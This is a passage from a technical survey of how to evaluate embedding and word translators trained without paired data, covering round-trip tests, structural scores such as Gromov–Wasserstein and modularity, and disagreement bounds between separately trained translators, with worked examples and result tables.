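The round trip returns every word to itself even though every translation is wrong. If the four Italian vectors are linearly independent, a linear map can carry out this relabelling exactly, so the cycle loss on these words is zero. The mean cosine to the nearest target is also 1, because each translation lands exactly on an Italian word. The relabelling would usually change the distances between words, which a round trip does not measure.

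There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign one of the four Italian words to each English word. Only the 24 that use each Italian word once allow a perfect round trip. Of those 24, one is entirely right and nine are entirely wrong. If we start with no idea which dictionary is correct, a perfect round trip raises the chance that ours is entirely right from 1 in 256 to 1 in 24. But it doesn't raise the expected accuracy, because the average number of correct words is one out of four among both the 256 and the 24.

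### Returning by way of an actual word

A stricter version of the test replaces F(x), the translation of a source vector x, with the nearest actual target vector y before translating back. The test passes if x is the source vector nearest to G(y).

If the map is orthogonal and its transpose is used to map back, any pair has the same cosine in both spaces, so the round-trip test is the same as testing for mutual nearest neighbours.

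A random rotation passes the vector-level test for every word, but it fails the item-level test for many of them. To estimate how many, suppose that n source vectors and m target vectors are spread evenly and independently over a sphere, so that the two spaces have nothing in common. The test for x involves m cosines between Wx and the targets, and n − 1 cosines between y and the other translated source words. The word comes back if the largest of these m + n − 1 cosines is one of the first m, which happens with probability

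m / (m + n − 1)

With lists of equal length, about half of the words come back by chance. Hubs lower this rate because only one word per hub can return.

The chance rate also depends on the lengths of the two lists. If we look up 10,000 source words among 200,000 targets and search only those 10,000 words on the way back, the formula gives 95%. With 200,000 source words and 10,000 targets, it gives 5%. Anyone who reports an item-level score should therefore repeat the test with several random rotations of the same data, which requires no matched pairs, and report the difference.

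The item-level test detects random rotations better than it detects consistent relabellings. All four words in the table above pass it because each maps to an actual Italian word and back.

### Training the two directions separately

A backward map computed from the forward map also undoes the forward map's mistakes, so the round trip hides them. Round trips are more informative with a separately trained backward map, which is less likely to make matching mistakes.

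When Bai and colleagues trained the two directions between English and Italian separately, the forward map mistranslated *second* as *terzo* ("third"), and the backward map correctly translated *terzo* as *third*. The round trip exposed the error because it didn't return the original word. When they trained both maps together with a cycle loss, the forward map still gave *terzo*, but the backward map now mistranslated *terzo* as *second*, so the round trip returned the original word even though both translations were wrong.

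A round trip can fail even when the forward translation is correct. The separately trained maps correctly took *three* to *tre*, but then took *tre* to *two*. They also took *before* to *prima* and *prima* to *first*, which are both correct because *prima* has both meanings. Even a perfect dictionary would therefore fail the test on some words.

If the errors in the two directions were independent, a successful return would be good evidence that the translation is right. Suppose each map is right for 80% of words and spreads its errors evenly over five plausible alternatives. Both maps would then be right for 64% of words, all of which return. A mistranslated word returns only if the backward map makes the reverse error, which happens for 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/5 = 0.8% of words. About 99% of the words that return would therefore have the right translation. But the errors are unlikely to be independent,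 because both maps learn from the same two sets of vectors and may confuse the same close neighbours.

Bai and colleagues also measured, for five language pairs, how often a word translated into the other language and back did not return as the same word. The table lists these failure rates next to the top-1 accuracy of the best of ten runs from English.

| From English to | Failed round trips, trained separately | Accuracy, trained separately | Failed round trips, trained together | Accuracy, trained together |
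|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 67.0% | 77.3% | 63.6% | 78.4% |
| German | 67.8% | 69.2% | 64.3% | 70.0% |
| Italian | 70.2% | 65.2% | 65.1% | 72.0% |
| Esperanto | 72.3% | 18.6% | 64.1% | 20.9% |
| Malay | 75.9% | 17.9% | 68.8% | 24.7% |

With separate training, the failure rate ranks the five language pairs in the same order as accuracy does. The rankings differ with joint training, where Esperanto has slightly fewer failures than German even though its accuracy is 20.9% and German's is 70.0%. Five pairs is a small sample, but we would expect this change once training optimises the quantity we want to use as a test.

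Even when the maps are trained separately, round trips do little to help certify a translation. Failure rates differ by only nine percentage points where accuracy differs by 59. The English–Spanish translator works well on the test dictionary, yet two-thirds of its round trips fail.

### Back-translating whole sentences

Machine-translation researchers apply the same idea to sentences and call it back-translation or round-trip translation. *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* describes a system that learns to translate between two languages using unmatched texts. To choose among versions of the system, the researchers translated sentences from each language into the other and back, compared the results with the originals using BLEU, and averaged the scores for the two languages.

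BLEU measures how much of a translation's wording also occurs in a reference text. It calculates the share of matching sequences for each length from one to four words, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the score if the translation is shorter than the reference. The reference is normally a human translation, but in a round trip it is the original sentence, so no human translation is needed.

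The researchers then compared the round-trip scores with ordinary BLEU scores on test sentences that had human translations. They used Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of two sets of scores and is 1 when the orders are identical. The correlation averaged 0.95 for deciding when to stop a training run but 0.75 for choosing hyperparameters across different runs, so the round-trip score was a good deal less reliable for choosing hyperparameters.

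These correlations come from a system with several other constraints on its output. Without them the score would be easy to defeat, since a system that copied each sentence unchanged would get a round-trip BLEU of 100. Four features of the design made this kind of solution unlikely:

- Training began from a word-by-word dictionary, which the researchers had learned without pairs by the method of Conneau and colleagues. On the larger French–English dataset this dictionary was 84.5% accurate.
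- The system also learned to restore sentences in each language after the researchers had dropped some words and shuffled others. This taught it to produce plausible sentences in both languages.
- Both languages shared one encoder and one decoder, and a discriminator pushed the encoder's vectors for the two languages towards the same distribution.
- The researchers held the forward translator fixed while they trained the backward one, and vice versa. Neither translator was therefore rewarded for output that was merely easy to reverse.

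Removing these supports lowered the scores sharply. On English-to-French image captions, the full system scored 27.5 BLEU after its first round of training. It scored 16.8 without the dropped and shuffled words, and 8.8 with neither the aligned word vectors nor the training on back-translated sentences. The high correlation therefore shows that round trips can rank systems that already have a fairly good starting point, but it is much weaker evidence about systems that start from nothing.

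### When a bad translation comes back well

Researchers disputed the value of round trips long before neural translation. According to Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, a 2005 paper by Harold Somers found that a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" could be translated back perfectly. Somers also found almost no correlation between the BLEU scores of forward translations and those of round trips. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) argues that BLEU was poorly suited to this comparison, and cites a 2010 study in which human ratings of round trips and one-way translations did correlate. According to Oksanen, the 2020 paper used measures of meaning instead of BLEU and found good agreement with human ratings for whole systems but weak agreement for single sentences.

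Recent results on large language models also support using round trips to rank systems. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, had six models translate English texts into seven languages and back. A language model then compared the results with the originals, and the scores correlated at 0.94 with user ratings of the models on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from different models. *M-GATE* (2026) points out that round trips are convenient because the judge only has to compare two English texts.

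Skorobogat and colleagues also tested 480 cases designed to be hard for round trips, including idioms and ambiguous words. The models ranked in much the same order as on the main benchmark, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. The ranking is stable, but since both sets of scores come from round trips, their agreement doesn't establish that the intermediate translations were right. The comparison with user ratings is better evidence, though it covers only six models, and it supports using round-trip scores to rank models more than to trust any particular translation.

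A bad translation can come back well if the backward translator repairs it. Oksanen studied this using 5,332 translated passages from farm machinery manuals, in 24 languages, with one planted error in each passage. A small language model translated each passage back into English, and an automatic check looked for the error. Oksanen ran the experiment before and after training the model on translations of other manuals from the same manufacturer.

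The training made the back-translations of unaltered text look better. Their character overlap with the English originals rose from 50.9 to 70.7 on a 100-point scale. But the share of planted errors still visible in English fell from 87% to 67%, excluding one type of error that the check could not measure reliably. For instructions that Oksanen had weakened from "must" to "should" or "may", the share fell from 94% to 30%. In one case, the Estonian text said that used oil *should* be collected, and the trained model translated this as *must*.

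The model had learned the usual wording of these manuals. Its repairs hid over 70% of the weakened obligations in passages close to its training text and 37 to 49% in new passages. A backward translator strongly biased toward typical source text can therefore improve the round-trip score while making it less useful for finding errors.

Networks can also hide information about the source in the translation. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied CycleGAN, which learns to convert between two kinds of images from unmatched examples. Like vec2vec, it combines discriminators with a cycle loss. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. In one case it turned a photograph of a white roof with black dots into a map with a plain grey roof, then reproduced the dots exactly when it converted the map back.

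The map held the information in a pattern too faint for people to see. Chu and colleagues added random noise to the maps with a standard deviation of about 1% of the brightness range, and this changed the reconstructed photographs almost as much as any larger amount of noise did. Compressing the map as a JPEG was enough to destroy the reconstruction. They explain that many different photographs correspond to the same map, so a map without hidden information cannot contain enough detail to restore the original. The networks can lower the cycle loss by storing the missing details somewhere.

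The hidden pattern can harm later uses of the images. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) describes a filter that removes it from artificial microscope images during training. Networks trained on the filtered images became better at outlining cell nuclei.

A flexible embedding translator could similarly send many inputs close to one target vector and use small deviations from that vector to record which input each came from. The vector-level round trip would then be nearly perfect. The item-level test removes this loophole by replacing the translation with an actual target vector, which discards the deviations. Adding a little noise before translating back is another possible check. Neither method detects the relabelling in the four-word example, which involves no hidden information.

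### Choosing among restarts by reconstruction error

The reconstruction error, or cost, by which *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation* compares its 500 runs is a nearest-neighbour distance in both spaces, not a round-trip score. If T is the forward map and S the backward map, the cost is

Σⱼ ‖yⱼ − T x_f(j)‖ + Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − S y_g(i)‖

where f(j) is the source word whose translation is nearest to target word j, and g(i) is the target word whose translation is nearest to source word i. A genuine cycle loss appears only in training, with a weight of 0.1.

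The choice of run matters because most runs fail. Only 16.8% of runs succeeded for English and Spanish, and only 1.2% (six out of 500) for English and Arabic. At a 1.2% success rate, a developer who tried 50 runs would have no successes more than half the time (0.988⁵⁰ ≈ 0.55).

The reconstruction cost identified the successful runs very well. These runs typically formed a separate group with much lower costs, and runs with costs far below the median almost always produced good translators. For English and Spanish, the chosen translator reached 82% accuracy after refinement, about the same as a map fitted to a dictionary. The researchers note that the cost could fail for isotropic data, whose vectors are spread equally in all directions, because many wrong maps would have equally low costs.

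The gap between two groups of runs is more useful evidence than the lowest cost itself, since some run also had the lowest cost for Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese, where the method did not work. The published cost distributions cover six language pairs on which the method worked. They also include a simpler variant that never succeeded for Italian or Arabic, which gives some idea of what a complete failure looks like. If there is no separate low-cost group, a developer should probably reject all the runs, though this rule would need testing on more failures.

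### The cycle loss as a training aid

A cycle loss can be very useful in training even though it is a weak measure of the finished translator's quality. Bai and colleagues provide good evidence of its usefulness because they repeated each experiment ten times. On their harder dataset, joint training with a cycle loss raised German-to-English accuracy from 0.00% in every separately trained run to an average of 33.4%. Finnish-to-English accuracy rose from 0.00% to an average of 18.9%.

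Mohiuddin and Joty found a smaller benefit from the cycle loss. When they removed parts of their system one at a time, the cycle loss generally mattered most. Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points before Procrustes refinement, and by 1 point or less afterwards. Their training also keeps the maps nearly orthogonal, which already prevents collapse and probably reduces the effect of the cycle loss.

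The neural networks in vec2vec have no such restriction. When Jha and colleagues removed the cycle loss from their GTE-to-GTR translator, top-1 accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.00. It also fell to 0.00 when they kept the cycle loss but removed the distance-preserving loss, which compares dot products within batches of vectors. The true counterpart then had an average rank of 4,197 out of 8,192, slightly worse than random guessing, so training with a cycle loss was evidently not enough to produce a correct translation.

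The ablation is weaker evidence about how much each component matters. The number of models in Jha and colleagues' compute budget suggests that they trained each reduced version of vec2vec only once. In a separate test between models built on different networks, the complete method reached 80% accuracy within ten epochs on only three of 15 seeds. At that failure rate, a single failure after removing a component could easily be bad luck. All five reduced versions failed, but that would happen about a third of the time even if none of the changes mattered (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The true figure could be lower, because some seeds might succeed with longer training. Repeating each version with several seeds would give a much clearer answer.

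## Scoring a translation by the structure of the two spaces

A translator that consistently relabels its targets can pass every round-trip test, but it usually changes which words are close to which. If *river* and *stream* are close in English, their translations should also be close in Italian. Structural scores therefore compare relations among many vectors at once. Most compare similarities within the source space with those within the target space. Modularity instead measures how well the translated source vectors mix with the target vectors.

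### Matching words by their similarities to one another

Suppose an English model gives a cosine of 0.8 between *cat* and *dog*, 0.4 between *dog* and *car*, and 0.2 between *cat* and *car*. An Italian model gives 0.7 between *gatto* (cat) and *cane* (dog), 0.4 between *cane* and *auto* (car), and 0.1 between *gatto* and *auto*. Each cosine compares two vectors from the same model, so we can compute all six without a translator.

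To score a one-to-one matching π, we can multiply each source similarity by the similarity of the two matched targets and add up the products:

score(π) = Σᵢⱼ Sᵢⱼ T_π(i)π(j)

S holds the source similarities, T holds the target similarities, and π(i) is the target matched to source item i. Finding the matching with the highest score is a quadratic assignment problem. An alternative is the Gromov–Wasserstein cost, which for a one-to-one matching of n points is the average squared difference between corresponding similarities:

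cost(π) = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ (Sᵢⱼ − T_π(i)π(j))²

Expanding the square gives the sum of all S², plus the sum of all T², minus twice the quadratic assignment score. The first two sums are the same for every one-to-one matching, so the two measures rank these matchings in the same order. The table gives both measures for all six matchings in the example.

| *cat* | *dog* | *car* | Correct words | Assignment score | Gromov–Wasserstein cost |
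|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *gatto* | *cane* | *auto* | 3 | 4.48 | 0.004 |
| *cane* | *gatto* | *auto* | 1 | 4.36 | 0.031 |
| *auto* | *cane* | *gatto* | 1 | 4.24 | 0.058 |
| *cane* | *auto* | *gatto* | 0 | 4.00 | 0.111 |
| *auto* | *gatto* | *cane* | 0 | 3.88 | 0.138 |
| *gatto* | *auto* | *cane* | 1 | 3.76 | 0.164 |

The correct matching has the highest score. Swapping *cat* and *dog* lowers the score only slightly, because the two words have similar relations to everything else. The lowest-scoring matching has one correct word, while the two just above it have none, so a better structural score doesn't always mean more correct translations.

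Three points are too few for the best score to be evidence that the matching is correct. They have only three pairwise similarities, and some matching always lines up the largest with the largest and the smallest with the smallest. If the Italian words had been *sale* (salt), *pepe* (pepper) and *luna* (moon), with the same three cosines, the best matching would have scored just as well. Twenty points have 190 pairwise similarities, so a close fit by chance is much less likely.

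The random rotation suggested above as a baseline for round trips is useless here because it leaves every similarity in T unchanged. A user could instead shuffle the similarities in T among the pairs and repeat the search to see how high the best score gets by chance. This baseline is somewhat too easy to beat, since shuffling also destroys regularities that any set of vectors has.

### The distance-preserving loss in vec2vec

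Jha and colleagues use a structural comparison as a training loss. For a batch of B source vectors xᵢ and B target vectors yᵢ, with F translating forward and G translating back, their published formula is

L = (1/B²) Σᵢⱼ [(xᵢ·xⱼ − G(yᵢ)·G(yⱼ))² + (yᵢ·yⱼ − F(xᵢ)·F(xⱼ))²]

If xᵢ and yᵢ represented the same text, a perfect translator between two spaces with identical geometry would have a loss of zero. But the training texts for the two models are different, so on a real batch even a perfect translator would have a positive loss. Taken literally, the formula would favour translations whose dot products are all close to the average. A version without this problem compares each batch with its own translation:

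(1/B²) Σᵢⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ − F(xᵢ)·F(xⱼ))²

This version penalises the constant translator, which makes every dot product equal to 1. But like the cycle loss, it is zero for every orthogonal map, including a random rotation.

The structural loss is more informative if we replace each translation with an actual target vector before taking dot products. A translator that sends *cat*, *dog* and *car* exactly to *cane*, *auto* and *gatto* has a loss of 0.111, the same as the Gromov–Wasserstein cost in the table, while the correct translator has a loss of 0.004. The structural comparison detects this relabelling, even though a round trip would return all three original words.

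### Gromov–Wasserstein matching of whole vocabularies

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, find a dictionary by minimising the cost directly. They allow soft matchings, which can divide a source word among several targets:

minimise Σᵢⱼₖₗ (Sᵢₖ − Tⱼₗ)² Γᵢⱼ Γₖₗ

Γᵢⱼ is the weight that links source word i to target word j. With n source and m target words, each row of Γ sums to 1/n and each column to 1/m, so no target word can be the main match for every source word. The two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions, because the formula never compares vectors across them. Memory limits the method to about 20,000 words. For larger vocabularies, a Procrustes map fitted to the soft matching translates the remaining words.

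They chose their settings using only this objective. In their training curves for English–French and English–Russian, the objective falls steadily while translation accuracy rises, and longer training does no harm. The finished translators reached a top-1 accuracy of 81.3% from English to French, about the same as a map fitted to 5,000 known pairs. From Russian to English they reached 43.7%, compared with 63.7% for the fitted map. The curves are good evidence that the objective tracks accuracy within a run, but they don't establish a value of the objective below which a translator is reliable.

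The score also depends on the scale of the similarities. If one model's cosine similarities are spread more widely than the other's, the squared differences partly measure that mismatch in spread. On the harder word-translation dataset from Dinu and colleagues, rescaling the two similarity matrices to the same range raised English-to-Spanish accuracy from 12.5% to 37.6%, and English-to-Finnish accuracy from 6.8% to 18.3%.

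The lowest achievable cost can measure how different two spaces are. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola computed it between languages, using the 2,000 most frequent words of each. The Romance languages were close together and Chinese was the most distant overall, as one would expect. But English was far from every other language, including French and Spanish, even though the method translates English into both with over 80% accuracy. They suggest that corpus size and other features of the data may affect these distances. A large distance between two languages is therefore a poor reason to reject a translator.

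### Choosing among matchings of cluster centres

Dar applies the quadratic assignment score to text embeddings. Individual texts have no counterparts to match, but broad topics should occur in both collections, so mini-vec2vec matches these first:

1. It divides each space into 20 clusters and computes the cosines among the cluster centres.
2. It looks for the matching of centres with the highest assignment score. There are 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings, so it uses a local search called 2-OPT, which swaps two partners whenever this raises the score.
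3. It runs the search 30 times and keeps the matching with the highest score, because a single run often stops at a poor one.
4. It repeats the whole procedure with 30 different clusterings, then describes each text by its similarity to all 600 matched centres.
5. It pairs each source vector with the average of the 50 target vectors whose descriptions are most similar, and fits a Procrustes map to these provisional pairs.

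Step 3 selects matchings by an internal score. Step 4 guards against bad selections, since a few wrong matchings have little effect on a description built from 30.

This first map is only rough. Across the 20 directions between five text models, its average cosine with the true counterparts, after centring, was between 0.22 and 0.44. After refinement, top-1 accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00, and the mean rank was never above 1.10 among 8,192 candidates. Each figure is an average over three runs, which varied very little. The structural score therefore only had to find a starting point that refinement could bring to this accuracy.

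Dar found failures only between GTE and GTR. With 20 clusters, the method often settled on a worse solution for this pair, with a top-1 accuracy of about 90% and a mean rank of 5 to 10. With 30 clusters, such failures were rarer, but some still occurred when translating from GTR to GTE.

These failures are mild, so they are hard to notice. Without pairs, a user would have only internal scores to distinguish a 90% translator from a 98% one. The assignment scores can't be used to choose between 20 and 30 clusters, because the score is a sum over 400 products with 20 clusters and over 900 with 30.

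### Failures of the search and failures of the score

A structural method can return a wrong matching because the search missed the best-scoring one, or because the best-scoring one is wrong. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, separate these two causes by using problems small enough to solve exactly. For each class, they average a vision model's embeddings of its images and, separately, a language model's embeddings of its descriptions. They then match the image averages to the text averages by Gromov–Wasserstein cost. With ten classes there are about 3.6 million possible matchings, so a computer can check every one.

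Several search methods were compared for one pair of models on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. The results are averages over repeated runs.

| Search method | Cost | Classes matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random matching | 1.81 | 6.5% |
| Entropic Gromov–Wasserstein | 1.31 | 33.5% |
| FAQ, a local search | 0.55 | 38.0% |
| LocalCKA, a linear approximation | 0.53 | 18.5% |
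| MPOpt, a solver for vision problems | 0.33 | 94.0% |
| Exact solution | 0.32 | 100% |

Only solutions at or very near the optimum were useful. Lowering the cost from 1.31 to about 0.5 barely helped, but lowering it further to 0.32 made every class correct. A developer comparing two mediocre solutions by cost could easily choose the less accurate one.

The lowest-cost matching can also be wrong. With a different language model, the exact solution for the most successful vision model matched only 80% of the same ten classes correctly. A better search could not have corrected those errors, because a wrong matching had a lower cost than the right one. Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* that an exact symmetry in the data can leave several matchings tied for the lowest cost.

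Some solvers can rule out a search failure without any known pairs. The solver by Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers minimizes an objective and computes a lower bound on its value over all possible matchings. If the solution it has found reaches this bound, no better matching exists, though the matching may still be a wrong translation. They obtained such guarantees for problems with up to 40 classes, but at 100 classes a large gap remained between the bound and the best solution found.

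They also ran a test in the opposite direction, starting from the correct matching of images to captions and shuffling more and more of it. The structural agreement between the two sides fell steadily. This shows that random errors lower the score on average, but it doesn't show that the correct matching scores higher than every wrong one. The agreement fell the same way when the vision and language networks were untrained, so the decline is not evidence that two models have learned similar concepts.

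### Modularity

The nearest-neighbour score from earlier uses only similarities between languages, and the assignment score uses only similarities within them. *A Resource-Free Evaluation Metric for Cross-Lingual Word Embeddings Based on Graph Modularity* (Fujinuma, Boyd-Graber and Paul, 2019) combines both. The method puts the translated source words and the target words into one space and connects each word to its three nearest neighbours, whatever their language. It weights each connection by the cosine similarity of the two words, or by zero if the cosine is negative. If the translator works, words should have neighbours from both languages.

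Modularity compares the connections within each language to the number expected by chance:

Q = Σₗ (eₗ − aₗ²)

Here eₗ is the share of connection weight that joins two words of language l, and aₗ is the share of connection ends, by weight, that belong to words of language l. If connections formed at random, a share aₗ² would join two words of language l. Dividing Q by its maximum, 1 − Σₗ aₗ², gives a normalised value of 1 when no connection crosses between the languages and about 0 when words connect regardless of language.

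Suppose two graphs each have three English words, three Italian words and seven connections of equal weight. In the separated graph, three connections join English words, three join Italian words and one joins an English word to an Italian word. Then e = 3/7 and a = 1/2 for each language, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 0.357. The maximum Q is 1/2, so the normalised modularity is 0.71. In the mixed graph, two connections join English words, two join Italian words and three join words across the languages. Then e = 2/7, Q = 0.071 and the normalised modularity is 0.14.

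Normalised modularity covers a similar range in real neighbourhoods. In an English–Japanese space, Fujinuma and colleagues found a value of 0.143 around "eat" and 0.672 around "firefox".

They then tested whether low modularity goes with good results, using five ways of mapping one language's embeddings to another's. Three used a bilingual dictionary, and the other two, MUSE and VecMap, used no pairs. The table shows averages for English paired with Danish, Spanish, Italian and Japanese. In the classification task, a classifier trained on English news articles sorts articles in the other language by topic.

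| Method | Modularity | Classification accuracy | Top-1 word translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 0.529 | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| Canonical correlation analysis | 0.513 | 50.2% | 3.1% |
| Orthogonal map | 0.452 | 62.8% | 10.6% |
| VecMap | 0.432 | 64.3% | 12.9% |
| MUSE | 0.431 | 71.1% | 11.8% |

The translation figures are low partly because the embeddings came from small corpora and the test excluded words in the training dictionary. Across methods and languages, modularity had a Spearman correlation of −0.665 with classification accuracy and about −0.79 with word-translation accuracy. Both are negative because lower modularity is better. In a third task, finding documents about disasters in Hungarian and Amharic, the correlation was only −0.378. That figure comes from ten combinations of method and language, so it could easily be due to chance. Fujinuma and colleagues suggest the correlation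 is weak because the task depends on a small set of disaster-related words, while modularity averages over the whole vocabulary.

A regression predicted classification accuracy for Danish and Italian from modularity and three other measures: a CSLS score, the cosine between known translation pairs, and a measure that uses human annotations of word meaning. Omitting modularity reduced the accuracy of the predictions far more than omitting any one of the others. A later test on fifteen languages showed that modularity is also useful for selecting MUSE runs. Developing it did require some labelled data, however, because the number of neighbours per word, three, was chosen for how well it predicted classification accuracy on German articles.

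Modularity's main weakness is that vectors can mix well without being correctly matched. Fujinuma and colleagues give the example of placing every word of both languages at a random point on a sphere. The positions are meaningless, but if the vocabularies are the same size, a word's neighbours are equally likely to come from either language. The normalised modularity is then about 0, which is better than every method's average in the table.

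Normalised modularity falls well below zero only if most neighbours come from the other language, which requires more than even mixing. Suppose one of each word's three neighbours is its correct translation and the other two come equally from both languages. Two-thirds of connections then cross between languages, and the normalised modularity is about −0.33. But the consistent relabelling from the section on round trips could produce the same value, since it places each English word exactly on a wrong Italian one. High modularity is therefore a useful warning that the two languages have stayed apart, but a low value doesn't show whether individual translations are correct.

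Low modularity is even weaker evidence of a good translation when the translator was trained adversarially, as in MUSE or vec2vec, because training against a discriminator already pushes the two sets of vectors to mix.

### Structural measures that need known pairs

Some measures of how alike two spaces are require matched items, even though they look like internal scores. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is one of the most common. It subtracts the averages from each space's similarity matrix, treats each matrix as one long vector, and takes the cosine between the two. The result is meaningful only if row i of both matrices represents the same item. A graph measure that Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić introduced in 2018 also requires matched items. It compares the neighbourhoods of words in two languages and correlates strongly with MUSE's accuracy, but Fujinuma and colleagues point out that it selects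 those words from a bilingual dictionary.

When computed on known matches, CKA predicts quite well where unpaired translation will succeed. Schnaus and colleagues computed it for pairs of models from seven fields, including medicine, chemistry and astronomy, and compared it with their unpaired method's results. CKA explained 69% of the variance in how highly the true matches ranked, and its Spearman correlation with ranking error was −0.82. A developer could use this to decide which kinds of models are worth trying, but not to check a new pair of spaces with no known matches.

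Without pairs, we can search for the matching that gives the highest CKA. If every item has a counterpart, the true matching is one of the candidates, so the maximum is at least as high as the true matching's CKA. A low maximum would therefore be good evidence that the spaces have different structures. A high maximum is weaker evidence that their structures are similar, because a wrong matching may have produced it.

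This reasoning requires the actual maximum, but a local search may stop well short of it. *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026) reports that Gromov–Wasserstein and two other unpaired methods did almost no better than chance at matching images to captions. The paper attributes this to the geometries of the image and text encoders, which it says are not yet similar enough to match on structure alone. That may be right for those encoders, but a failed search is not enough to establish it.

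In tests on text models by Jha and colleagues, the Gromov–Wasserstein optimal-transport baseline failed between models built on different networks. It failed even though both spaces contained embeddings of the same texts, which made its task easier than vec2vec's. Mini-vec2vec succeeded on the same pairs of models, so the spaces had enough common structure, but the Gromov–Wasserstein search didn't find it.

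A better search also helps with images and captions. Schnaus and colleagues start from cluster matching like Dar's but replace 2-OPT with a stronger solver, and found that the quality of this first matching mattered more than any other choice in their method. On the captioning dataset mentioned earlier, their method ranked the true match 15% of the way down the list on average, compared with 22% for mini-vec2vec. Clusters corresponded better across the two spaces than individual neighbourhoods did, so the method finds the right kind of scene more often than the right caption. They consider it an open problem to predict from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough to align.

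## Measuring disagreement between translators trained separately

The scores so far evaluate one translator or matching at a time. If the data allow two incompatible translators with equally good scores, we can't tell from one translator's score that the other exists. *Estimating the Success of Unsupervised Image to Image Translation* (Benaim, Galanti and Wolf, 2017) proposes searching for the second translator. Its translators work on images, for example turning photographs of shoes into line drawings, and are trained on unmatched collections of each.

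After a translator G₁ is trained, a second one, G₂, is trained to fit the target data about as well while giving outputs as different from G₁'s as possible. If G₂ ends up far from G₁, at least one of them is badly wrong. If the search finds only near copies of G₁, and the correct translator is among those it could have found, G₁ is probably close to correct.

### Two maps that fit equally well

Suppose an English model places three words on a line, with *cold* at −1, *mild* at 0 and *hot* at 1. An Italian model has three vectors at the same positions, but we don't know which word each one represents. One translator leaves every number unchanged, and another flips every sign. Both map the English vectors exactly onto the Italian ones, pass every round trip and preserve every distance, so their earlier scores are the same. But they give opposite translations of *cold* and *hot*, so at most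 one is right.

The two maps differ by 2 on *cold*, 0 on *mild* and 2 on *hot*, an average of 1.33. If one of them is correct, our map's average error is either 0 or 1.33, so it is at most the average disagreement. We can't tell from the disagreement which map is correct, but on that assumption both translate *mild* correctly, because they send it to the same place.

Adding *scorching* at 3, with an Italian counterpart also at 3, rules out the flip. The flipped English vectors now lie at −3, −1, 0 and 1, while the Italian ones lie at −1, 0, 1 and 3, so turning one set into the other requires moving the vectors by at least 1.5 on average. Only the map that leaves the numbers unchanged still fits, and the disagreement falls to zero.

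### The bound and how to estimate it

Let y be the true translator, and let R[G, H] be the average distance between the outputs of G and H over the source items. Let P be the set of available translators that fit the target data to within some tolerance. For any G* in P, the triangle inequality gives

R[G₁, y] ≤ R[G₁, G*] + R[G*, y]

Choose G* to be the member of P closest to y. We can't identify it, but its distance from G₁ is at most the largest distance from G₁ to any member of P. Therefore

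R[G₁, y] ≤ max R[G₁, G₂] + min R[G, y]

where both G₂ and G range over P. The maximum is the disagreement, which we can estimate without pairs. The minimum is the gap between the truth and the best translator in P, which we can't. Benaim and colleagues assume that this gap is small.

To estimate the disagreement, they train G₂ to minimise

disc(G₂) − λ R[G₁, G₂]

Here disc(G₂) is a discriminator's estimate of how far G₂'s output distribution is from the target distribution. The weight λ sets how strongly training pushes G₂ away from G₁. For each dataset, λ is set to the largest value at which disc(G₂) stays below 0.2.

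A developer can use the same procedure to choose when to stop training G₁ or how many layers to give it, by keeping the version with the smallest disagreement. The developer must first discard versions that don't fit the target data. In the three-word example, a translator that always returns 0 differs from each of the two good maps by only 0.67 on average, so the procedure would select it.

To estimate the error on a single item x, they replace the average distance with the distance between G₁(x) and G₂(x), and give x half of the total weight in training. This requires training a new G₂ for every item, which would take a lot of computation for a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

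A bound on the translation error for a single embedding could confirm its match. If the error on x is at most b, the true counterpart of x lies within distance b of G₁(x). If the target collection contains the counterpart and only one vector in the collection lies that close, that vector must be the counterpart.

Training may miss the most distant G₂, though, so the measured disagreement can be lower than the true maximum. Galanti, Benaim and Wolf (2018) acknowledge in *Generalization Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with WGANs* that finding the exact maximum is computationally infeasible. A small disagreement is therefore weaker evidence than a large one. This matters especially for methods as unstable as vec2vec, where training could easily fail to find an alternative translator even if one exists.

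### The assumption about the true translator

In the four-word example, suppose the Italian model places the word for *mild* at −1 and the word for *cold* at 0, so the correct translator now swaps these two words. If the only available translators are the one that keeps the numbers and the one that flips them, the disagreement is still zero, but two of the four translations are wrong and the average error is 0.5. The inequality holds because the gap is also 0.5, but a user without pairs can measure only the disagreement.

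A broader set of translators is more likely to contain the true one, but it also contains more translators that fit but are wrong. Benaim and colleagues therefore use a form of Occam's razor, assuming that even the simplest family of networks able to fit the target data contains a well-fitting map close to the true one.

Galanti and colleagues offer some evidence for this from a network that converts photographs of men into photographs of women. With fewer than six layers, the network failed to produce convincing images of women. It worked best with six or eight, and with more layers the outputs stopped corresponding to the inputs. They judged the results by looking at the images.

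Orthogonal maps are a natural simple family for embeddings. Dar's nearly perfect results with almost orthogonal maps support the assumption for the text models tested. The assumption is much less safe for distant languages such as English and Chinese, where even a Procrustes map fitted to a dictionary got most words wrong.

Galanti and colleagues describe their earlier argument as "not rigorous" and try to fill the gap with a measurable quantity, the distance between the translated and target distributions. Their theorem requires some well-fitting translator to be loosely similar to the true one, which for rotations means within 60 degrees of it.

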